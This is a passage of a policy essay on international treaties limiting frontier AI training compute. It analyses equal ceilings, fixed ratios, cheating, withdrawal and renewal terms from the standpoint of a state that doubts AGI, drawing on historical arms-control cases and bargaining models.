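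The ceiling would leave the leader with some of its other advantages, including the models it has already trained. Suppose an American company owns a model that took 10^26 operations to train, a hundred times the limit. Under the MIRI draft, it could go on using the model, but no Chinese company could train another of that size. China could match it only with algorithms that needed a hundredth of the computation. Since the computation needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year, developing them would take a little over four years. The draft also bans much of the research that would produce those algorithms. If the ban worked, the American model could stay ahead for as long as the treaty lasted. For models above the ceiling, an equal limit combined with a research ban would therefore work much like a freeze. Negotiators could avoid this by having those models retired or letting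 every signatory use them.

The draft also states no limit on how many chips companies may use to run existing AI. With seven times as many chips, the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies of a model of the same size, or let each copy work on a problem for longer. Chip factories would keep producing, so this advantage could grow during the treaty.

Algorithms matter most if the treaty limits computation but not research. AI would keep improving, as Finke points out, and two countries training at the limit would differ mainly in how well they used the computation they were allowed. If the whole seven-month lag came from better American algorithms, those algorithms would give the same advantage as about 1.9 times as much computation. China would have to discover them for itself, or wait for them to be published or leaked.

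### What a fixed ratio would do

A fixed ratio gives each country an allowance, perhaps of chips or training operations, and keeps the proportions the same even if the totals rise. Suppose the United States could use five units of computation in its largest training run for every three in China's. If both had the same algorithms, China could match a given American model once those algorithms became two-thirds more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, that would take between five and six months.

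So a ratio of five to three would roughly preserve China's current lag in models. A ratio of about seven to one, based on present shares of the world's chips, would correspond to a lag of around 22 months, three times the current one. Under either ratio, China could make better use of its allowance, but it couldn't close the gap by building more, which is how trailing countries have usually caught up in industry.

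### Whose lead the limits would protect

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese commentators said its real purpose was to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay in front will want the others to slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Xin Qiang, an American studies scholar at Fudan University, argued more generally that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

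The *Global Times*, which published both articles, is a partisan source, and its experts were not setting out government policy. But the experts had a good case against this proposal. Amodei had said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could while preserving the American lead, according to a Reuters report that Chen cites. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation. Combining an American slowdown with measures to slow China would keep China about as far behind as it was, or put it further behind.

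Scher and colleagues make a much more drastic proposal, and they list among its drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Americans who want to keep that lead would have good reason to object.

Both complaints can be right because they are about different designs. A freeze or a fixed ratio based on present shares protects the leader. An equal ceiling below the leader's current level removes most of the value of its lead in training. The MIRI draft mainly proposes such a ceiling, so it is largely right about what the United States would give up. Chinese critics could still object that American companies would keep their best existing models and far more chips to run them on.

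How much a trailing state loses from a freeze also depends on what would have happened without one. A freeze would deprive China of first place if it was about to overtake the United States, but would help it if it was falling further behind. The *Global Times* argument relies on the first possibility, which the record-low gap reported in *China Daily* supports. Ahmed's warning of a nine-month gap supports the second.

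The evidence on chips is mixed as well. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028, an increase of about three-quarters. World capacity would grow more than fourfold in that time if it kept doubling every seven months. But Huawei as a whole may be gaining on Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia's lead in total output would fall from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. Huawei would be catching up so slowly that a freeze of a few years would set it back little in chips, though a freeze of decades might set it back a great deal.

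### The Washington Naval Treaty

States have tried a fixed ratio before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. Article IV allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Japan could have 315,000 tons, or 60% as much, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Article VII applied the same 60% ratio to Japan's aircraft carriers. The treaty also limited the size of individual ships equally, so no country could build a battleship over 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 16 inches.

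Japan's navy had wanted a fleet 70% the size of America's. *Kaigun* (1997), David Evans and Mark Peattie's history of the Japanese navy, explains that planners believed a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, and at 60% it would be 1.67 times. Many officers therefore believed that Japan could be defended at 70% but not at 60%.

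The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% anyway. He had concluded that Japan could not win a shipbuilding race against American industry, according to the historian Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006). Japan's bargaining position was also weakened because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew its delegates would settle.

Japan got a good deal in return. The United States scrapped more than ten capital ships that it was still building. In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to add bases or fortifications in many of their Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. As a result, an American fleet sent against Japan would have had no major base nearby. Japan also saved money when its navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. Without the treaty, Japan's naval strength would probably have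 fallen well below 60% of America's.

Japan also took advantage of gaps in the treaty by building many cruisers, destroyers and submarines, whose total tonnage no agreement limited until the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The United States meanwhile left much of its allowance unused for years. For much of this period, Japan was closer to American strength than the official ratio suggested.

Japan lost the right to seek equality, and its politics made that loss more and more important. A "fleet faction" of officers treated it as a national humiliation. Their leader, Katō Kanji, had opposed the 60% ratio in Washington. By 1934 the faction had prevailed over the officers who supported the treaties. In talks in London that autumn, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", an equal ceiling to replace the ratio. The United States and Britain refused, and on 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it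 would leave the Washington treaty. Article XXIII required two years' notice and kept the treaty in force until at least the end of 1936. If one country withdrew, the treaty ended for all of them, so the limits expired on 31 December 1936.

Japan's leaders ended the treaty in the name of equality. Japan was then free to build as it liked, and it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. But the United States was also free to build, and in 1940 it authorised an increase of about 70% in the size of its navy. In 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength to about 30% by 1944. The treaty had restrained the stronger country more than the weaker one.

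A fixed ratio for AI would be harder to maintain than one for battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, because a better algorithm can make the same chips far more useful overnight. But the politics could be very similar. A Chinese government that accepted three-fifths of the American allowance while it doubted AGI might find the quota intolerable once it changed its mind. If it then left the treaty, the United States would also be free to build, with a much larger supply of chips.

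## How a rival could exploit a state that accepted limits

A rival could exploit a state that doubts AGI even if the limits treated both sides equally. It could break the limits in secret, or leave the treaty lawfully when it was ready to build faster. It could also keep demanding more concessions to stay in the treaty. It might also have given the doubting state much less for signing than its signature was worth. A rival that expects AGI to be decisive has a strong motive to do any of these things, and the doubting state is likely to notice late.

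### Breaking the limits in secret

A secret violation would not need a very large data centre. At the rate assumed earlier, a thousand H100 chips would pass MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations in about twelve days. Ten thousand chips, an eighth of the estimated capacity at Horinger, would complete a training run a hundred times the ceiling in about four months.

The usual answer to cheating is inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal in which one state promises not to arm and the other watches it. The deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race, and the watching state uses part of the saving to reward compliance. If it catches the other cheating, the reward stops. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the potential cheat will comply if:

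(s + (1 − s) × d) × R ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that a round of cheating succeeds, d is the chance that inspectors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded, R is the reward at stake, G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying. A state that succeeds also loses the reward, because in the model everyone can see when a state has armed.

Suppose an attempt to cheat costs the rival 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and the reward for complying, which the rival loses if caught, is worth 20. A doubter who thinks AGI would be worth 60 to the rival will calculate that inspectors need to catch only about 17% of attempts. If the rival expects AGI to be worth 200, inspectors need to catch 94%. Above 210, even perfect inspection would not deter it. The doubter could therefore agree to inspections that seem strict by its own estimate of AGI's value but are far too weak to deter a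 rival with a higher estimate.

More inspection can create a different danger. Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection can do both. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though, in their account, it had nothing to hide. It feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. Limits on battleships in the same period worked better, partly because spies could check them and no state had to admit inspectors.

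The problem may be worse for AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone", because civilian and military uses are so mixed that checking one would expose secrets about the other. A state that had spread AI through its factories, ministries and armed forces would have many such secrets. If it saw the treaty as a minor concession, it might not think hard about what foreign inspectors could learn in its data centres.

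The best evidence of a secret violation would probably be missing chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and tamper-resistant hardware that could report or restrict how each chip was used. Inspectors would look for hidden production lines and unregistered stockpiles, and would take some finished chips apart. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one from an altered batch of a thousand, and would almost certainly sample one from an altered batch of ten thousand. Sampling would not help with chips from a factory the inspectors didn't know about.

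Aarne and Petrie therefore expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations as well. A government that thinks AGI is unimportant is unlikely to assign many spies to this, or to keep enough AI specialists to interpret what they find. Hidden research would be even harder to detect, since a few dozen people could work on better algorithms without using an unusual number of chips.

Finke assumes that a great power would keep to an AI agreement mainly to protect its reputation. But a good reputation matters most to a state that still needs to trade with others, and Finke is unsure that a state with advanced AI would need to. If AGI were decisive, the rival might care least about its reputation just when it had the most to gain from cheating.

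### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States once gave up a weapon it thought it could do without, while its main adversary secretly built more. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, the American programme had just come to fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. But Nixon's officials considered the weapons unpredictable and of little military use to a country with a nuclear arsenal. Their view was much like that of a government that accepts AGI is possible but expects it to make little difference.

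The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. Britain had proposed a treaty to ban research on biological weapons and allow on-site inspections. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated a final text with the United States that left out both provisions. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

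The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants were ready to make germs if war seemed likely, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of the order. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, put its workforce at about 70,000.

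The American decision to give up biological weapons doesn't seem to have been the only reason Soviet leaders expanded their own programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits much of the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind the West and saw that the military would pay for it to catch up. He probably argued that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new weapons.

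Many people in the programme also doubted that the Americans had really stopped. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. When a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons facilities in 1972, its leader complained that the tour was superficial. American intelligence had added to this doubt by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to tell Moscow falsely that a covert programme continued. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention.

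A rival that expects AGI to decide the contest between great powers may find it hard to believe that any state would sincerely give it up, even one that doubts AGI. The rival might then cheat because it assumes the doubter is cheating too. Inspectors would have to convince each state that the other was complying.

For most of two decades, the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made American officials suspicious, but the decisive evidence came from the director of a Soviet laboratory who defected to Britain in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it to American and British leaders. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Large AI data centres are much easier to see than germ laboratories because they need a great deal of power and cooling, but a secret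 research team might stay hidden just as long.

The United States lost fairly little. It gave up a working arsenal and its lead in the field, and for years it underestimated a threat to its allies. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and ways to deliver them. But its bombers could not have carried them to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile. The likely targets were Europe, NATO forces there and China. The Soviet Union never used the weapons against any of them.

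This comparison needs care, mainly because the United States had nuclear weapons. It could have answered a biological attack with a nuclear one, so it still had a deterrent after giving up its biological weapons. A state that gave up AGI might have no such substitute, since even nuclear weapons would not stop a rival from pulling far ahead economically. AGI might also speed up every later stage of AI research, whereas the Soviet Union's biological weapons did not help it build better ones faster.

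### Leaving with a head start

The rival may not need to cheat, because most arms treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice. Withdrawal favors the side with the shorter breakout time, which is how long a state needs to build AI beyond the limits after leaving or breaking them.

According to Finke, the fastest planned schedule for building a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, and the quickest completion of any frontier data centre so far took about four months. From these figures, Finke recommends four months' notice, but was thinking of a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquired enough chips to compete. The same notice period might do much less to protect one signatory from another.

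Suppose the rival gives four months' notice of withdrawal and already has all the chips it needs. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, it could lawfully have used them to run existing models in monitored data centres. It stays within the limits until the notice expires, then switches the chips to training. The doubter has no suitable data centre and starts building one on the day it receives the notice.

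If the doubter takes 12 months to build, the rival can train for eight months before the doubter can begin. If it takes four months, they start together. In general:

months of exposure = build time + delay in deciding to build − notice period

If the answer is no, the state is not exposed. The delay matters because a government that doubts AGI may see no reason to respond. Its ministers could easily spend three months arguing over whether the rival's withdrawal was a bluff.

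| Doubter's build time | Exposure if it starts at once | Exposure if it waits three months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | None | 3 months |

At the current pace, the rival's models would be able to do tasks nearly five times as long by the time the doubter started training eight months later, according to the earlier lag formula. If the doubling time had fallen to two months, they would be able to do tasks 16 times as long.

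The four-month case also understates the delay for a state that is short of chips. If the rival's training run takes two months and the doubter has a seventh as many chips, the doubter would need 14 months for the same run. Both would start in month four, but the rival would finish in month six and the doubter in month 18. With a 12-month build, the doubter would finish in month 26, 20 months after the rival.

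A state that has spent years on applications would have engineers who knew how to run AI, and perhaps a good number of chips. But if those chips were spread across hundreds of small sites, as many of China's have been, it would have to gather and connect them before it could train a large model. Its best researchers might have moved to other fields, or abroad. The 12-month figure is for builders in constant practice, so a state starting again after a long gap might well take longer.

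Some of the rival's preparations would be visible, though none would have to break the treaty. It might build far more data centre capacity than its companies needed to run existing models, install the very fast connections between chips that large training runs require, or employ a big team of training specialists who had little to do. A government that looked only for violations would have no reason to report any of this.

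The rival could promise not to leave, or to share the benefits if it did. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why such promises fail when power shifts far enough and fast enough. Powell considers two states dividing something valuable when no court can enforce their agreement. Either can fight for all of it, but fighting destroys part of it.

Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100, fighting would destroy 20 of it, and each state has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 from a fight, so both would do better by splitting it evenly for 50 each. Now suppose one state's chance of winning will soon rise to 80%. It could then expect 64 from a fight and would accept no less, so the most it can credibly promise the other state is 36. The other state can expect 40 by fighting today, so it fights before the balance shifts, even though both would have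 been better off with a bargain that the rising state could be trusted to keep.

A smaller shift would not have this effect. If the rising state's chance of winning went up to only 70%, it could expect 56 from a fight, and it could credibly leave the other state 44, which is better than fighting. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for promises to fail is:

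shift in the chance of winning > d / (1 − d)

where d is the share that fighting destroys. When fighting destroys 20%, promises fail if the shift is more than 25 percentage points. When it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough to make fighting worthwhile, which may be why nuclear powers can put up with large changes in the balance between them. A trade war or a technology race destroys much less. If the cost is 5%, a shift of just over five points is enough.

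Powell assumes that both states see the shift in power coming. A state that expected a rival with AGI to overtake it would refuse the treaty, leave it first or demand compensation while it could still bargain. A doubter would not expect the shift, so it would do none of these. Its mistake might keep the peace, since the doubter would have no reason to start a conflict. But it would learn whether the rival would keep its promises only after losing the power to enforce them.

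### Asking for more once the doubter depends on the treaty

Staying in the treaty might suit the rival better than leaving. Once ending the limits would leave the doubter many months behind, the rival can threaten to end them unless the doubter makes a concession. The doubter might agree because the concession is small, then face another demand.

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models this kind of bargaining as two states dividing territory. In each round, the first state demands a new division and the second either accepts it or goes to war. The more territory a state holds, the better its chance of winning a war. Accepting a demand therefore gives the second state another period of peace but leaves it weaker when the next demand comes.

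In Fearon's model, the two states never fight if small changes in territory cause only small changes in the chance of winning. The first state always demands the most that the second will accept. The long-run outcome depends on how much each piece of territory adds to military strength. If it adds little, the demands shrink and the division of territory stabilizes. If it adds a lot, the state that starts weaker can lose nearly everything through a series of concessions, each better for it than war.

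A simplified example shows how quickly this could happen to a doubter. In it, the two states are dividing the AI chips that the treaty allows, rather than territory. Each starts with half the chips and has an even chance of prevailing in a confrontation. A confrontation would also harm the doubter as much as losing 5% of the chips, so it would expect to end up with the equivalent of 45%. Because the doubter believes chips don't affect future bargaining, it accepts any demand that leaves it with at least 45%, and the rival's share rises to 55%.

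But the doubter is wrong about the chips. Suppose each percentage point of the chips the rival gains adds 1.5 points to its chance of prevailing. That chance is now 57.5%. The doubter can expect only 37.5% of the chips from a confrontation, so the rival can demand 62.5%. Its next demands raise its share to about 74%, then 91%, then 100%. The doubter has given up all its chips in five steps without accepting any deal that seemed worse than a confrontation. If each point had added only half a point to the rival's chance of prevailing, the rival's share would have levelled off at 60%.

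In Fearon's model, the weaker state understands how each concession will hurt it later. It still concedes, but in smaller steps, which shrink towards zero as it puts more weight on the future. A state that doubts AGI is especially exposed because it judges chips by what they can do for its factories today and overlooks their effect on the next round of talks.

Fearon finds that states may go to war if the balance of power jumps instead of changing smoothly, as when an army crosses a mountain range. Gaining control of the last few clusters able to train an AGI might cause such a jump. A state that understood this would refuse to give them up, even at the risk of a serious confrontation, while a state that doubted AGI might trade them for a tariff cut.

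The rival's demands would have limits, at least against a nuclear power. In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Fearon argues that a state with nuclear weapons and no AGI would still be very dangerous to invade and could resist coercion over its vital interests. Even a good missile defence might not protect the attacker, because the other side could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. This is a strong argument against the fear that AGI would let one great power conquer another. It applies much less to a state without nuclear weapons, or to demands over patents, market access or chip allowances that no government would risk a nuclear war to refuse.

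The content of a demand is a better warning sign than its size. If the rival asks for money or for purchases of its farm exports, the doubter loses something but can still refuse later demands. If it asks for chips, wider inspection rights, control of the body that verifies compliance or the closure of a research institute, the concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. Demands made shortly before each treaty review, with hints about withdrawal, would suggest that the rival had noticed how much the doubter now needed the rival to stay in the treaty.

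### Selling the signature too cheaply

The rival's easiest gain might come before the treaty takes effect. Fearon (1998) explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states first have to bargain over which deal to make and then have to enforce it. States that expect a deal to last and care a lot about the future are less likely to cheat, because they have more to lose. But they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, since they will have to live with those terms for years.

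A doubter that thinks the treaty covers a minor technology has little reason to hold out for a large payment. Suppose that by giving up frontier AI it would lose 40 if AGI were decisive and nothing otherwise. If it puts the chance of a decisive AGI at 5%, it expects to lose 2 and will sign for anything more than that. The rival, which puts the chance at 50%, might be willing to pay 20. Both governments would be pleased with a payment of 3, but the doubter would get 17 less than it could have, and if AGI did prove decisive, the payment would cover only a small part of its loss.

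Even without believing in AGI, the doubting state could have won larger concessions if it had noticed how much its rival wanted the treaty. It mistakenly based its demands on what frontier AI was worth to itself, when the rival, because of its own fears, would have conceded much more. For instance, the doubting state could have asked for relief from export controls or for access to foreign markets.

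Asking for more is risky because the doubter doesn't know the most the rival would concede, and if it asks for too much, the rival may walk away. On the payoffs used earlier, that could be much worse for the doubter than signing in return for little. Hard bargaining might also convince the rival that the doubter secretly believed in AGI, and make it more suspicious of cheating. The doubter should probably push for more than its own estimate suggests, but not so much that it endangers a useful treaty.

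The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return. When it later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, it could not offer to give up its arsenal in exchange for inspections. That probably mattered little to officials who considered the weapons nearly useless and had nuclear weapons to fall back on. A state that stopped frontier AI research before talks began, because it saw no point in continuing, would give away its bargaining position in the same way.

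A state that doubts AGI would find it hard to notice that it was getting too little in return for accepting limits, since it believes it is giving up something it doesn't need. The rival's behaviour would be more revealing. Its negotiators might accept the doubter's first demand without haggling, or offer large concessions on trade or territory to keep a clause about computer chips that the doubter's own officials had treated as a formality.

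## Choosing the length, review and exit terms

A negotiator for a state that doubts AGI has to worry both that the government might come to believe in AGI and be stuck in a treaty it no longer wants, and that the rival might withdraw as soon as it is ready to build AGI. Easy exit terms protect a government that changes its mind, but they also help a rival that wants a head start.

### A short fixed term

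States that are unsure how a treaty will affect them often ask for one that expires. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2005) treats a fixed term as insurance against later events that could change the treaty's value. In her model, states use fixed terms more when they are uncertain and averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. A random sample of economic, security, environmental and human rights agreements fits these predictions. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* cites her figures showing that about half of security treaties have a fixed term, averaging five years. In *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), Koremenos writes that states that are very uncertain about the consequences of cooperating often won't sign without a fixed term.

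Her earlier article *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) explains that states use the time to learn from experience how a treaty divides its gains, and then renegotiate. Renegotiation is less useful when other events make the treaty's effects hard to identify.

Frontier limits would make this kind of learning very difficult. If the limits hold, nobody builds AGI, so five quiet years look the same whether AGI would have been decisive or useless. Koremenos's 2001 model also assumes that the parties start with the same beliefs about what they don't know, and that renegotiation reflects what they have learned but not changes in their bargaining power. A doubter and its rival start with very different beliefs, and the doubter should fear a change in bargaining power. A government confident that AGI is unimportant may also feel too certain to ask for a short term, so its advisers would have to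 press for one.

The 1899 Hague peace conference set a short term for its ban on dropping explosives from balloons, a weapon that many delegates thought nearly useless. A committee first favoured a permanent ban, but an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, persuaded it to accept five years. He argued that balloons could not yet be steered or aimed, but that later inventions might make bombing accurate enough to shorten wars. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the ban had lapsed by the end of 1905. Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan stayed out when a second conference renewed it in 1907, and in 1911 Italy dropped bombs on Libya from aeroplanes.

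The short term did what Crozier wanted, because states that had given up a poor weapon could reconsider once it became effective. But the ban covered only the use of balloons in war. Any country could keep designing aircraft while it lasted, so no country fell years behind because of it. A state leaving frontier limits after five years, however, might have no recent experience of training large models.

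A fixed term still limits how long a government that changes its mind must wait to act. If it is equally likely to change its mind at any point in a five-year term, it will wait two and a half years on average for the treaty to end. Because the expiry date is known in advance, a government that needs 12 months to build a data centre can start a year before the treaty ends. The rival can prepare for the same date, and will probably do so more seriously. It can also demand concessions in exchange for renewal.

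### Review conferences

Supporters of permanent treaties often offer regular reviews instead of an expiry date. The United States tried this when it negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The first American and Soviet drafts had no time limit. Onderco recounts that American officials expected objections and hoped a review conference after five years would satisfy the objectors.

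America's European allies objected to making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. A German official feared that it would stop German industry from keeping up with modern technology. Switzerland also thought a permanent promise was hardly conceivable in a field that changed so fast. Italy proposed a term that would renew automatically but let states leave at each renewal if they gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit, and the superpowers settled on a term of 25 years, although Germany had wanted five to ten.

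When the term ran out in 1995, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. The European governments that had demanded the limit no longer wanted to use it. By Onderco's account, the United States had reassured them with conventional military aid and security guarantees, and several of them had come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable. Most of the remaining opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries, which complained that the nuclear powers had not disarmed. But a majority of the parties could extend the treaty for everyone. A doubter that wants an expiry date as protection should therefore insist that the limits lapse for any state that doesn't agree to renew them.

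A review protects the doubter less than an expiry date does, because the limits continue if the review conference fails. A review may even make the limits stricter. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) includes a draft treaty that requires a meeting at least once a year to review the ceiling on computation. Miotti and Wasil expect dangerous AI to need less computation as algorithms improve, so the ceiling would tend to fall. The doubter would want a say in each reduction, but every meeting would give the rival an opportunity to ask for further cuts.

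Under the MIRI draft, the executive council would hold a review conference every three years, but only a consensus of its members could amend the treaty. If the doubter were the United States or China, it could block amendments but could not get the ceiling raised if the other objected. A smaller state outside the council could only make recommendations.

### Conditions for relaxing the limits

A relaxation condition raises or removes the limits once the parties agree that a specified event has occurred. In a 2026 paper on this problem, Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that named a condition for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt only with a state that wanted to leave early.

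Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy: whether meeting the condition would show that the parties had dealt with the risks, even when companies and governments were trying to manipulate it.
- Verifiability: whether everyone could tell, from evidence they trusted, that the condition had been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a state that changed its assessment of AI would have a plausible way out.
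- Precedent: whether similar conditions had worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks them in the order accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability, precedent. In doing so, Finke assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they all expect it to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. To support the first assumption, Finke cites a statement on AI risk signed by prominent American and Chinese figures, and argues that states willing to negotiate limits would probably take the danger seriously.

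That last link doesn't hold for a doubter, which is willing to sign for the opposite reason. Finke does expect some signatories to worry about risk more than others, but the assumption about benefits fails completely for a state that thinks AGI is distant or unimportant. Finke also explains that a state very worried about AI will care less about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, while a state that expects large benefits will care more about accuracy. A doubter has neither belief, so it would plausibly rank sovereignty first, followed by verifiability, precedent and accuracy.

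The table gives Finke's grades and two illustrative scores, which Finke does not calculate. Low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the order each party would rank them.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Score in Finke's order | Score in a doubter's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 19 | 19 |
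| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 19 | 24 |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 17 | 20 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 21 | 21 |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | 18 | 17 |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 | 19 |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium | – | – |

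Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's readiness for powerful AI, scores best in Finke's order. In the doubter's order, a simple time limit scores best by a wide margin. The exact scores matter little, but because their orders differ, the two governments could both negotiate in good faith and still want different treaties.

Conditions based on preparedness would also give the rival considerable influence. One possible test is whether a capable model can resist well-paid attackers trying to make it produce harmful output. Another is whether researchers can explain a model's outputs using a complete list of the concepts it uses internally. The state with more frontier researchers would be better placed to judge whether anyone had passed, and a doubter that had failed to keep its own specialists might have to rely on the rival's judgment. Incidents are easier to count,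 and one database recorded 370 in 2025, including 211 that involved malicious actors. But Finke points out that somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

Finke's recommended treaty combines several of these ideas. The limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The organisation resembles the one states created for the ozone layer. They agreed in 1985 to research the problem and added binding limits two years later, whereas Finke's treaty would impose limits immediately and settle the conditions for relaxing them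 later.

For the doubter, the treaty's best feature is that it can end without anyone proving that AI has become safe. But in year five, a government that still doubted AGI would see little reason to fight over technical conditions, so the rival could largely write them. If the rival preferred to race by then, it could refuse every proposal and let the treaty lapse. A refusal on the last day would give the doubter no notice, so the doubter should ask for the renewal decision to come at least a year before expiry.

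### Leaving for extraordinary events

Many arms treaties let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Each state judges this for itself, so a state that stopped doubting AGI could use the clause without persuading anyone, and its rival could do the same.

The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which it and the Soviet Union had limited their defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty had no time limit and required six months' notice to withdraw. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Two days later, work began on silos for interceptor missiles in Alaska, at a site that crews had started clearing in the summer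 of 2001. Russia objected but could not stop the withdrawal. It lost little at first, because it had far more missiles than the new system could shoot down.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that a long notice period makes sudden, opportunistic exits less likely while still letting states leave if conditions change. The notice period can also outlast the government that wants to leave. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, just after he lost re-election. The United States was out for 107 days (Huikuri 2023).

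Finke's four-month withdrawal period is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author examined. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### Why equal exit rights are unequal

An equal right to leave favours the side with the shorter breakout time, even if the other side is the one that withdraws. If the doubter withdraws from a two-party treaty, it also frees its rival, which can break out sooner. The doubter may therefore be unwise to use its right to leave.

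Negotiators could try to correct this with unequal notice periods. In the earlier example, the rival needed two months to train a model, while the doubter needed 12 months to build and 14 to train. Suppose notice from either state starts both notice periods, and each state must keep to the limits until its own period ends. The table counts months from the day of the notice.

| Notice period for rival | Notice period for doubter | Rival finishes | Doubter finishes | Rival's lead |
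|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | Month 6 | Month 26 | 20 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | Month 14 | Month 26 | 12 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | Month 26 | Month 38 | 12 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | Month 26 | Month 26 | None |

Lengthening the waiting period from four months to 12 helps the doubter a lot, because it can build while the rival waits. Extending it to 24 months for both sides adds no further benefit, since the doubter's finished data centre would stand idle for a year. The rest of the rival's lead comes from its larger supply of chips, and only a longer wait for the rival than for the doubter removes it. These unequal periods have to apply whichever state leaves. If the doubter's departure released the rival from the limits after 12 months, the rival would again finish a year ahead.

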